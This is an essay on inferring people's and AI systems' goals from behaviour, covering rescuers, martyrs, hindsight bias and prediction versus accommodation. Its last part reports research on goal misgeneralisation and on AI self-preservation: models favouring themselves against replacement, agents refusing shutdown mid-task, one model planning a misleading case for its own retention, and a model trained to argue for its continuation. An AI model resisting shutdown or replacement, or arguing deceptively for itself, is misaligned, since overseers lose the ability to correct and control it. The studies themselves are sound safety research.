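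Most people who hid Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe had to keep doing so for months or years, so reflex alone can't explain their actions. In *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), Samuel and Pearl Oliner compared 406 rescuers with 126 people who had not rescued Jews. The two groups were similar in age, sex, education and where they had lived during the war. The rescuers were more likely to remember their parents teaching them to care about all kinds of people, and less likely to remember them stressing obedience.

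The Oliners also classified rescuers by what led them to help the first time. About 37% responded mainly to the suffering of the person in front of them. Another 52% acted mainly out of obligation to a group whose rules they accepted, such as a church or a resistance network. The other 11% acted on a principle, such as justice, that they held independently of any group. These three groups resemble the couriers in the table. If the last group described their motives correctly, their answers are also some evidence for what Batson called principlism.

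But the rescuers were explaining decisions they had made about forty years earlier, after many of them had been honoured for their courage. More than 70% said they first decided to help within minutes, so many may have found their reasons afterwards. The comparison group may also include people who had the same ends but no opportunity, since someone who would have hidden a family if asked still counts as a non-rescuer. Two-thirds of the rescuers began helping because somebody asked them to. In *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000), Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the data and found that being asked was strongly linked to helping.

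### The comrades nobody writes about

Most biographers don't have even this kind of comparison, because they choose their subjects for the way they died. Suppose that 15 out of 20 martyrs for a cause wrote passionate letters about it in their youth, and so did 75 out of 100 comrades who survived. The letters would not help to explain who died, because they were equally common in both groups. A biographer who studied only the martyrs could still conclude that early passion leads people to die for the cause. Once a biographer knows the ending, such letters also look more significant than they did at the time, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

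Families and archives also have less reason to keep the letters of people who survived, so those letters are more likely to be lost. Scholl's last letter has little to do with politics, and it was kept mainly because the Gestapo arrested her the next morning.

The records that do survive were usually written for a particular reader. Willi Graf, another member of the White Rose, is an example. On 26 February 1943, four days after the Scholls were executed, he told the Gestapo that he had been completely under Hans Scholl's influence. A biographer with only that transcript might conclude that Graf had no cause of his own and died because he was easily led. But blaming Hans, who was already dead, was also a way to protect people who were still alive, and the Center for White Rose Studies credits Graf with shielding all his friends.

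His letters to his family give a different impression. He was allowed to write home once a fortnight during nearly eight months in prison, and the article *Willi Graf* quotes him saying that he trusted in God and could be glad in spite of everything. He may have believed every word, or wanted to comfort his parents, or both. Even if the letters were sincere, we couldn't tell from them whether he had resisted the Nazis for God's sake, for Germany's or for his friends'.

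## Explaining a death afterwards and predicting one beforehand

Graf's letters fit several accounts of what he died for, and a biographer with a different theory could probably find lines to support that one too. The complaint on LessWrong about just-so stories came from this worry. A fact supports a claim only when we would be less likely to find that fact if the claim were false. If a biographer could fit some terminal goal to any life, they would find one for Graf whether or not he had it, so finding it would give us no reason to think he did.

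### How to fit any life

Suppose a biographer writes that the organiser's terminal goal was land reform. A reader points out that she turned down an invitation to campaign in the next district, so the biographer explains that she wanted reform only at home. She once accepted a weaker law to get some comrades released, so the biographer adds loyalty as a second terminal goal. She missed an important vote to sit with her sick mother, so the biographer adds family as a third. The reader then asks why she stayed to die if she valued her own life for its own sake, as most people do. The biographer replies that survival can never have been one of her terminal goals.

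The last reply is a mistake, because people can give up one terminal goal for another. The larger problem is that the biographer can adjust the account to fit whatever the organiser did. If she had fled across the border, the biographer could have ranked survival as her highest goal again, and the account would have fitted her life just as well.

Suppose she made ten important decisions, each between two courses of action, so that there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible records of her choices. If the biographer starts with ten candidate goals, and each goal implies a definite choice in every decision, at most ten of those records fit any of the goals. Someone who decided everything by tossing a coin would have less than a 1% chance of producing one, so a fit would be impressive. If the biographer may add or demote a goal after each decision, all 1,024 records fit, and the biographer could attribute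 terminal goals even to the coin-tosser. Psychological egoism can likewise fit any behavior if its defenders find a new hidden benefit behind every act.

Changing an account to fit an awkward fact is sometimes reasonable. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, they proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Astronomers later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals were reasonable because people could check them by looking for the planet. The biographer's claim about loyalty is also reasonable if it implies something else we could check, such as that the organiser sent money to her comrades' families when nobody expected her to.

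### Why a successful prediction counts for more

Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates facts when someone builds it to fit what is already known, and that it makes a prediction when it implies something not yet verified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. This view is puzzling at first, because the theory and evidence are the same in both cases.

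Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) offers one explanation. A theory overfits when it fits the accidents in its data along with the real pattern. If ten measurements are scattered around a straight line, a sufficiently complicated curve can pass through all ten but may miss an eleventh by a wide margin. The straight line misses most of the ten but usually comes closer to the eleventh. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it includes no safeguard against overfitting. A successful prediction is then valuable partly as evidence that the theory's maker did not overfit the data.

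People do many things for incidental reasons. The organiser may have turned down the invitation because she had a cold. If so, a biographer who explains her refusal by a special goal has invented a goal to fit one accident, and will wrongly predict that she will refuse the next invitation.

Statisticians have ways to discourage this, including the Akaike Information Criterion. *Model Selection*, a book chapter on the criterion, notes that overfitting is a greater danger when a hypothesis comes from a larger range of possibilities. The criterion takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data and subtracts 1 for each adjustable quantity, so an extra quantity is worth adding only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. We can loosely treat a goal as such a quantity. A goal that raises the probability of a single decision from 50% to 95%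 isn't worth adding, because it makes the record only 1.9 times as probable. If it does the same for two decisions, the record becomes 3.6 times as probable, which is enough to justify adding it.

Under this rule, a single very surprising act could also justify attributing a new goal to someone, and dying is often such an act. But the rule penalizes the biographer for adding only one goal, even if they tried hundreds before finding one that fitted. It also works best with many repeated observations, which biographers rarely have.

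None of this makes an account with one goal more likely than an account with four. *Model Selection* denies that simplicity is a universal guide to truth, and treats appeals to it as substitutes for background facts about the subject. Here, the relevant fact is that people want many things. The biographer's mistake was to introduce each goal to explain a single act and never use it again.

The date of an attribution may matter even when the evidence for it is the same. Suppose a friend wrote before the organiser's death that the organiser wanted land reform for its own sake, and a biographer wrote the same sentence afterwards. The same letters would support both. Ioannis Votsis (2013), in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, wants to keep contingent considerations such as timing out of judgements about how well evidence supports a hypothesis. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, describes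 a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she had already gathered, and we feel that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has. Votsis's view and this reaction both make sense if a real prediction is evidence about the method behind a claim. The biographer may have adjusted the sentence to fit the death without noticing, which the friend could not have done.

### What people think they would have known

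The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how well people notice such adjustments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). In the first experiment, he gave students at two Israeli universities short descriptions of real events: a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two cases from psychotherapy. Each description came with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned some students to read only the description and others to read an added sentence saying which outcome had really happened. Three of the four groups who read this sentence were told a false outcome. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

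These are the average estimates for the war from one set of 100 students, 20 in each group.

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to about 171%, although at most one of the outcomes can have happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the four events. In every one, students who thought an outcome had happened rated it more probable. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

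The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence about the war reported that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In another group of students, those who knew no outcome rated the sentence's relevance at 4.28 out of 7, compared with 5.78 for those who thought the British had won and 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the outcome can also change how people read Sophie Scholl's letter about the *Trout Quintet*. Because she died, a reader may see someone saying goodbye to the spring, but if she had escaped into the crowd, the same letter would look like the work of a student with every reason to live.

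Fischhoff acknowledged that it can be reasonable to revise an estimate after learning what happened. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how well they fought. So in his second experiment, he told 80 students an outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still an average of 9.2 points higher than those of students who really did not know. In a third experiment, 94 students estimated what other students had said. Those who knew an outcome attributed some of their own hindsight to students who had never heard it, by an average of 8.7 points.

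Later attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three. One from 2021 repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect. The two more recent attempts failed, and one of them, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), concluded that the original study doesn't replicate well. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found a clear bias, but also found that people could undo it. Participants who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it 58.9% on average, then lowered this to 49.2% when asked to judge it without hindsight. So hindsight probably affects people's judgements, but they may be able to correct for it when they try.

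A biographer's safest course is to find readers who don't know who died. They could read the early letters of twenty people who died for a cause and a hundred comrades who survived, with names and later events removed, and write down what each person wanted and would refuse to do. If these judgments predicted who died no better than chance, the biographer would know that the letters had seemed revealing only because of how the lives ended.

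### Explanations that could not have been predictions

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) that an explanation can be good even if it would not have let anyone predict the event. One of his examples is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so a doctor shouldn't predict it for any particular patient. If a patient does get it, the doctor can still explain it by the syphilis.

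Scriven was opposing Carl Hempel's view that an adequate explanation gives grounds on which we could have expected the event. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel objected that syphilis alone can't explain why one patient developed paresis when so many others with syphilis did not. Each seems right about a different question. Murphy's devotion to the republic, if that was his motive, could explain why he refused food when most people in Cork went on eating, but not why he died when nine other men fasted for longer and lived.

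Scriven's reply shows that we can explain a death without having been able to predict it. People can also deliberately make a forecast false. If the police officer tells the organiser that she is bound to stay, she may leave the district for a week just to prove him wrong, even though she wants land reform as much as ever.

But the comparison with paresis is of only limited help to the biographer. A doctor can test the patient's blood for syphilis, the only cause of paresis, without relying on the paresis itself. A biographer often infers the goal from the death it is supposed to explain, and people can go to the same death for different ends, as in the example of the four couriers. Scriven's argument therefore defends attributing a goal to someone only if there is other evidence for that goal.

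Scientists who study past natural events face a similar difficulty, since nobody can rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs. Carol Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, says that scientists often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful predictions. The predictions they do make are usually too vague to settle much. A trace can settle a dispute if one hypothesis explains it much better than its rivals do. For example, unusual amounts of iridium in the rocks support the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. For the organiser, such a trace would be a letter turning down guaranteed food for the district's children because the offer left the landlords in place.

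Heather Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that an explanation should help us make new predictions, though she doesn't want to revive the idea that explanation and prediction have the same structure. It is reasonable to ask the same of biographers. Their account of a death should lead us to expect something we didn't already know, even if they couldn't have forecast the death itself.

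### Checking a goal against the rest of a life

When checking for overfitting, a prediction is a claim about facts nobody used to make the theory, even if those facts are a century old. A biographer can therefore form an attribution from half of a dead person's letters and test it on the other half, or on papers found later. Finnur Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers on the subject commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by time. If time were all that mattered, an attribution to a dead person could never be tested on that person's own life.

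The Cork hunger strike is a small example. Someone who had read only the prisoners' October cable, which included the words "if need be", might conclude that they saw dying as a means and expect them to eat once further deaths would achieve nothing. Their decision to eat in November fits that prediction, though nobody today can read the cable without knowing anything about how the strike ended.

Setting evidence aside for a test leaves less to learn from. A biographer who has forty letters and sets aside twenty may miss the one that would have suggested the right goal. When the subject lived a short life and left few papers, it may be better to use all the evidence and guard against overfitting in some other way.

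A person's goals also affect what she would have done in situations that never arose. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, it may be true that the organiser would have given up land reform for a guarantee of food, although nobody offered her one. This answers part of the just-so objection, because an attribution can have definite content and be true even if nothing in the person's life tested it. But that doesn't provide evidence for the attribution, so a biographer who says what the organiser would have done still needs to point to a similar choice she actually made.

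### Twenty deaths among a million supporters

Even an excellent account of people's goals would usually fail to predict who will die for them. In a hypothetical movement with 1,000,000 supporters, 20 will die for the cause. A test correctly flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else.

| | Will die for the cause | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49,999 | 50,017 |
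| Not flagged | 2 | 949,981 | 949,983 |

Only about 1 in 2,800 of the people flagged will die for the cause, so a researcher who predicted a death for each of them would almost always be wrong, even with a test far more accurate than most psychological tests. For half of these predictions to be right, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than two people in every 100,000.

The test is still informative, because the people it flags are about 170 times as likely to die for the cause as the people it doesn't. Suppose it works by identifying those who value the cause more than ten times as much as their own lives. Most of them will never face a choice like the courier's, because their errands will be safe, the commander will send somebody else, or the war will end first. They will die of other causes, although they have the same goal as the 18 who die for it. So an explanation of why those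 18 people died may be true even though nobody could have used it to identify them beforehand.

The table doesn't show that the account is true. The test might work for reasons that have little to do with goals, for example because it flags people who live near the front. To find out, the researchers should look at things flagged people do often, since deaths are too rare to help much. If the account is right, flagged supporters who live far from the fighting should also turn down bribes and volunteer for unpleasant work more than their neighbours do. With 50,000 such supporters, even a modest difference would be visible within a year.

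### When an attribution is worth making

A goal attribution is informative if it meets three conditions that the organiser's first biographer ignored. First, it should be simple, with each goal explaining several of the person's choices rather than just one. Second, it should rule out some conduct, and the biographer should be able to say which. "She wanted the children fed" rules out continuing with land reform after learning that it would feed nobody, unless she had some further reason to continue, whereas "She did what mattered most to her" is compatible with anything she might have done. Third, it should hold for choices the biographer didn't use to form it, without adding or demoting a goal each time.

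An attribution can meet all these conditions and still leave open whether the goal was terminal. A biographer who adds that the organiser wanted land reform for its own sake has to name a choice, such as refusing the guarantee of food, that the organiser would have made differently if she had wanted reform only as a means to something else. If the biographer can't name one, readers can't check the added claim against the organiser's life.

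## Reading the goals of trained AI systems from what they do

Researchers can do something close to rerunning a trained AI system's decision with one belief changed, which nobody can do for the organiser's last day. They can start copies of the system in the same state and give each a slightly different situation, with no copy remembering what happened to the others. They can count how often the system makes the same choice, whereas a biographer has only one departure to interpret. Researchers can also record what goes on inside the system as it chooses, and sometimes change it to see whether the choice changes.

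Researchers can therefore test AI systems in altered situations much more easily than they can test people. They still have to think of the right situations, though, and some systems may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, which lay at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. The agent learned to play well, and its behaviour was equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end.

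The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Anyone who had watched only the training levels and knew that only coins earned a reward would probably have said the agent wanted coins.

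"The end of the level" was ambiguous too, because every level ended in a wall. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, the researchers made a wall that it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A researcher who had looked inside the agent and inferred its goal from these estimates would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

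Counting coins would also have been a misleading measure of the agent's interest in them, because an agent that runs to the right will often bump into a coin on the way. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

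Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure, and also that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins elsewhere. The goal an agent pursues can therefore depend on whether it has been in situations where two possible goals required different actions. The organiser may never have had to choose between land reform and feeding children, in which case even she might not have known which she would choose.

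### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent that came to pursue a means beyond the point where it was useful. The agent moved through a maze of keys and chests, and each chest it opened earned a reward and used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. The researchers then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay made its reward worth less. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. This looks rather like Mill's miser, who goes on collecting money he will never spend.

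In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran related tests on OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, which they hadn't trained for the task. They gave it a text picture of a small grid, told it to reach a goal square, and let it move one step at a time. Letters in the picture marked a key and a door, and the instructions explained what the letters meant.

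| Version of the grid | Use of the key | Runs in which the agent picked it up |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Opens the door | 100% |
| No door | None | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, with a key on one | None | 67.3% |

Each of the first two versions was run 100 times. In the version with no door, about 97% of the agent's moves were still the best available, but three-quarters of the remaining moves took it towards the key. In the two-path version, the agent could pick up the key without going out of its way. An agent with no interest in the key and no other reason to prefer either path would have picked up the key about half the time.

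To check for such other reasons, the researchers ran the agent on matching grids without a key. Its routes with and without the key overlapped by about 66% on average. Some of the difference may be due to chance rather than the key, because an agent that chooses partly at random can take different routes on two runs through the same grid.

If the agent wanted the key for its own sake, it wanted it only a little, since it usually skipped the key in the version with no door. An agent might pursue a weak terminal goal only when doing so takes little effort. The agent may also have picked up the key because it mistakenly expected to need it, in which case the key was a means to something else. Or it may have been following a habit. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with following its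 instructions.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a similar problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, a learned response is more likely. Smith and colleagues recommend testing language models this way, by changing what a model believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

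Researchers can't tell from pick-up rates alone why the agent collects the useless key. They could tell the agent that the key opens nothing. If it then left the key alone, it had probably been picking it up because of a mistaken belief. They could also call the same object a spoon. If the agent collected keys but ignored spoons, it would probably be responding to the word. If it kept collecting the object under any name, and found new ways to reach it when they moved the walls, the case for calling the object a goal would be stronger.

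Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal rather than following a fixed set of responses, by comparing how probable its path would be in each case. In a simple grid, one simulated agent kept walking to the place where its goal used to be. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 0.07 for another agent, which had memorised a single route and got lost when they moved its starting point. This method can identify a memorised route, but the first agent would have got the same score if it had wanted to reach that place only as a means to something else.

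### Looking inside the agent

Arghal and colleagues also examined their agent's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. They trained probes, small programs that learn to predict a particular fact from these numbers. The better kind of probe correctly identified what was in about 70% of the grid's squares, and on average it placed the goal less than two steps from its true position.

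With this map, the researchers could ask whether a bad move meant that the agent had no such goal or only that it was wrong about where things were, a question biographers also ask about people. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were among the best available on the map the researchers had read from inside the agent. They conclude that many of the agent's failures came from a poor picture of the grid.

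In most conditions, however, the agent's moves made less sense on the decoded map than on the real one, which casts doubt on this conclusion. If the probes had read the agent's beliefs accurately, its moves should have made at least as much sense on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues explain that the agent's sense of position was blurred, while their map put the agent and the goal in exactly one square each. When they allowed up to ten possible positions, the agent's moves fitted better, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

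The researchers also tried changing the agent's internal activity directly. This altered its moves only when they changed every layer of the model at once, so they leave open whether the information they had read from that activity was causing the moves. Even if it was, it shows only where the agent was heading. Someone who found a map in the courier's pocket with the town marked on it would learn where she was going, but not whether she went for her family or for independence. The grids in this part of the work also had no keys, so the results don't settle what the agent was doing when it picked up a useless key.

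### Accepting replacement

Most people who die for a cause give up something they want, because most people want to live. We can't assume that an AI system wants to keep running. One that accepts shutdown may have no preference about it, in which case it isn't making a sacrifice. Theorists of AI risk expect many capable systems to come to prefer running as a means to their other goals, because a system that has stopped running can't achieve them.

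Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this preference without asking models about it, since training may teach a model to deny it. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another. The newer system always had a higher average test score, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model judged the same scores twice, first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement. They counted it as self-preservation when a model favoured keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second.

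Of the 23 language models tested, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, while choosing at random each time would give 25%. Models were most likely to favour themselves when the two systems' scores were close.

The researchers also had models compare the two systems without playing either role. Several of the models with high rates agreed with these neutral judgements much more often when answering as the newer system than as the older one. The researchers infer that the inconsistency comes mainly from the older system's resistance to replacement. But the newer system had better scores, so anyone arguing for it would often agree with a neutral judge.

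A model might just argue for whichever side it is given, as a barrister does for a client. A model that always did this would score 100% on this test without caring which system the company used. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests. It then planned to argue for keeping the old one by bringing up stability and integration costs, which nobody had mentioned. Migliarini and colleagues call this deceptive, but it also reads like preparation to argue an assigned side. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about tests of deception, because a model that plays a deceptive character may not be trying to deceive anyone.

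Instructions also changed the results a great deal. One model's rate fell from 76.6% to 32.1% when it was instructed to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues interpret the remaining 32.1% as a sign that the bias is persistent, although it isn't far above the coin-tosser's 25%. They acknowledge that they measured revealed preferences, not the motives behind them.

A low rate is no easier to interpret. The table gives a fuller breakdown of the answers from three models. (The figures differ slightly from the averages above.)

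| Model | Favoured itself in both roles | Favoured the other system in both roles | Install the new system, in both roles | Keep the old system, in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.0% | 0.0% | 22.8% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% | 0.9% | 41.4% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 23.7% | 66.3% | 6.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely favoured itself, but its role affected its answers in about 27% of scenarios, mostly by making it favour the other system. It recommended the new system 90% of the time when it was the system facing replacement, but only 70% of the time when it was the new system. In a further test, where the researchers told models their real names and real test scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that it may be too deferential. A system that defers to everyone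 can accept replacement without giving up anything it wants.

To show that a system had given something up, we would need to see it choose to continue when little was at stake and accept replacement when more was at stake. Some of the models did roughly this. In the role of the old system, they favoured themselves when the new system was barely better and gave way as the gap between the two widened, as an agent with a weak preference for continuing would. But a barrister assigned to argue for the old system would behave in much the same way, since a case becomes harder to argue as the evidence against it grows. If a model accepts replacement however small the gap, we have no sign that it had a preference to overcome.

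### Stopping in the middle of a task

Questionnaires about replacement leave out the work that an agent might want to finish. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests of seven models, telling agents to stop partway through computing tasks. The agents usually complied. Depending on the set of tasks, about 1% to 4% of responses did not, though the share was higher for some models. Some agents justified not complying by saying that the task came first or that they had nearly finished it. Some also doubted that the instruction was genuine.

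If we take the agents' remarks about unfinished work at face value, they treated staying on as a means of finishing the task. Researchers could test this by letting another copy finish the work and seeing whether the agent still declined to stop. Biyani and colleagues warn that the agents' stated reasons do not establish what motivated them.

In another, smaller test, the instruction to stop came from someone with no authority to give it, and the agent had no way to check. The models that stopped most often for an authorized instruction also tended to stop for the unauthorized one. Their compliance looks more like a general readiness to stop than a decision that stopping was worth what they gave up.

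### Training the trait in

Researchers can also train a trait into a model, so that they at least know where it came from. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small language model to treat its continued operation as worth preserving, using three kinds of example answer. For the first, a larger model wrote answers that expressed the trait. For the second, it rewrote those answers to make the reasons for continuing more explicit, such as the loss of accumulated knowledge and unfinished work. Answers of the third kind still recommended keeping the system, but gave only ordinary practical reasons and did not mention the model's own stake.

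They then put each trained model through 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and another AI model scored the results from 1 to 10. The model trained on the most explicit reasons showed the trait most strongly. In one conversation, it played a university help-desk assistant, and the user repeatedly asked for a short note about a technical incident. The model kept recommending that the university leave it available, and scored 8 out of 10.

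The spread of self-preserving talk doesn't show that this model adopted the reasons as its own or wants to continue, because behaviour can evidently spread to new situations without a reason that covers them. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers if it had seen only examples, and 94.5% if each example began with a sentence stating the rule. When they replaced that sentence with an irrelevant remark about the question belonging to a larger set, the model still boxed 62.5%, which they can't explain.

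Researchers who train a trait into a model may still know only what it learned to say. Smith and colleagues make this point about models trained to deceive. They think the beliefs and motives of these models are about as hard to establish as those of ordinary models.

Changing a model's internal activity has not settled the question either. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) tried to make a very small model accept shutdown rather than continue. The final test had 192 scenarios, half about shutdown, and presented the two possible answers in both orders. The method changed the model's choice in only two scenarios, and in each for only one order of the answers. Davaripour says the labels for the two answers don't imply a motive, and a choice that depends on which answer comes first is hardly a settled preference.

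### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by supposing that it pursues that goal as well as possible. For example, supposing that a mouse in a maze is pursuing the cheese lets us predict its choices very well if it always takes the best route there, but doesn't help if it wanders at random.

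Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their example, the maze contains a black hole instead of cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so wandering at random reaches it as well as any other behaviour would. MacDermott and colleagues have a rule that a system can't be directed towards something it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the rule applies here depends on how we choose to describe the mouse's options.

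Their more important objection is that a goal can be described in more or less detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and it may want the cheese now or later. We can always add another detail and ask whether it belongs to the goal. They also point out that if two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

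They are no more optimistic about identifying a system's goals by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways, so there may be no internal sign common to them all. A mouse could also be searching for cheese while aware only of something yellow.

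Langosco and colleagues had tested almost exactly that last possibility. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Rajcic and Søgaard could rightly answer that the goal can still be described in more than one way, since the agent may want yellow things or just bright things. But researchers could test those two descriptions against each other too. The beholder chooses which descriptions to compare but doesn't determine which object the agent goes to. The objection therefore shows that no test can describe a goal completely, but particular questions about the goal can still have objective answers.

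Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the program they used on the small networks may have been the wrong kind to find the difference. It also read the networks' fixed settings, whereas Arghal and colleagues read a model's activity while it was working and recovered roughly where the model placed its goal.

The doubt about whether good predictions reveal an agent's goals is harder to answer. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that watches simulated pedestrians and infers which kinds of places they like and which places they believe are closed. Many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any finite record of behaviour, so the researchers could check the program's inferences only because they had created the pedestrians and knew the right answers. A comparison program predicted the pedestrians' destinations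 about as well without basing its predictions on the beliefs and desires it had inferred. Good predictions therefore don't show that a program has identified what an agent wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations than try to measure their goals, though they accept that existing measures can be useful tools. Watching behaviour may be enough for many safety purposes, since an operator may need to know only what a system will do, just as the police officer needed to know only what the organiser would do.

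We can predict what an agent will do without knowing which of its goals are terminal. In the grid with the locked door, the agent has to get the key to reach the goal square, so we could predict its moves equally well whether we suppose that it wants both for their own sake or only the square. The two suppositions give different predictions only when the agent no longer needs the key.
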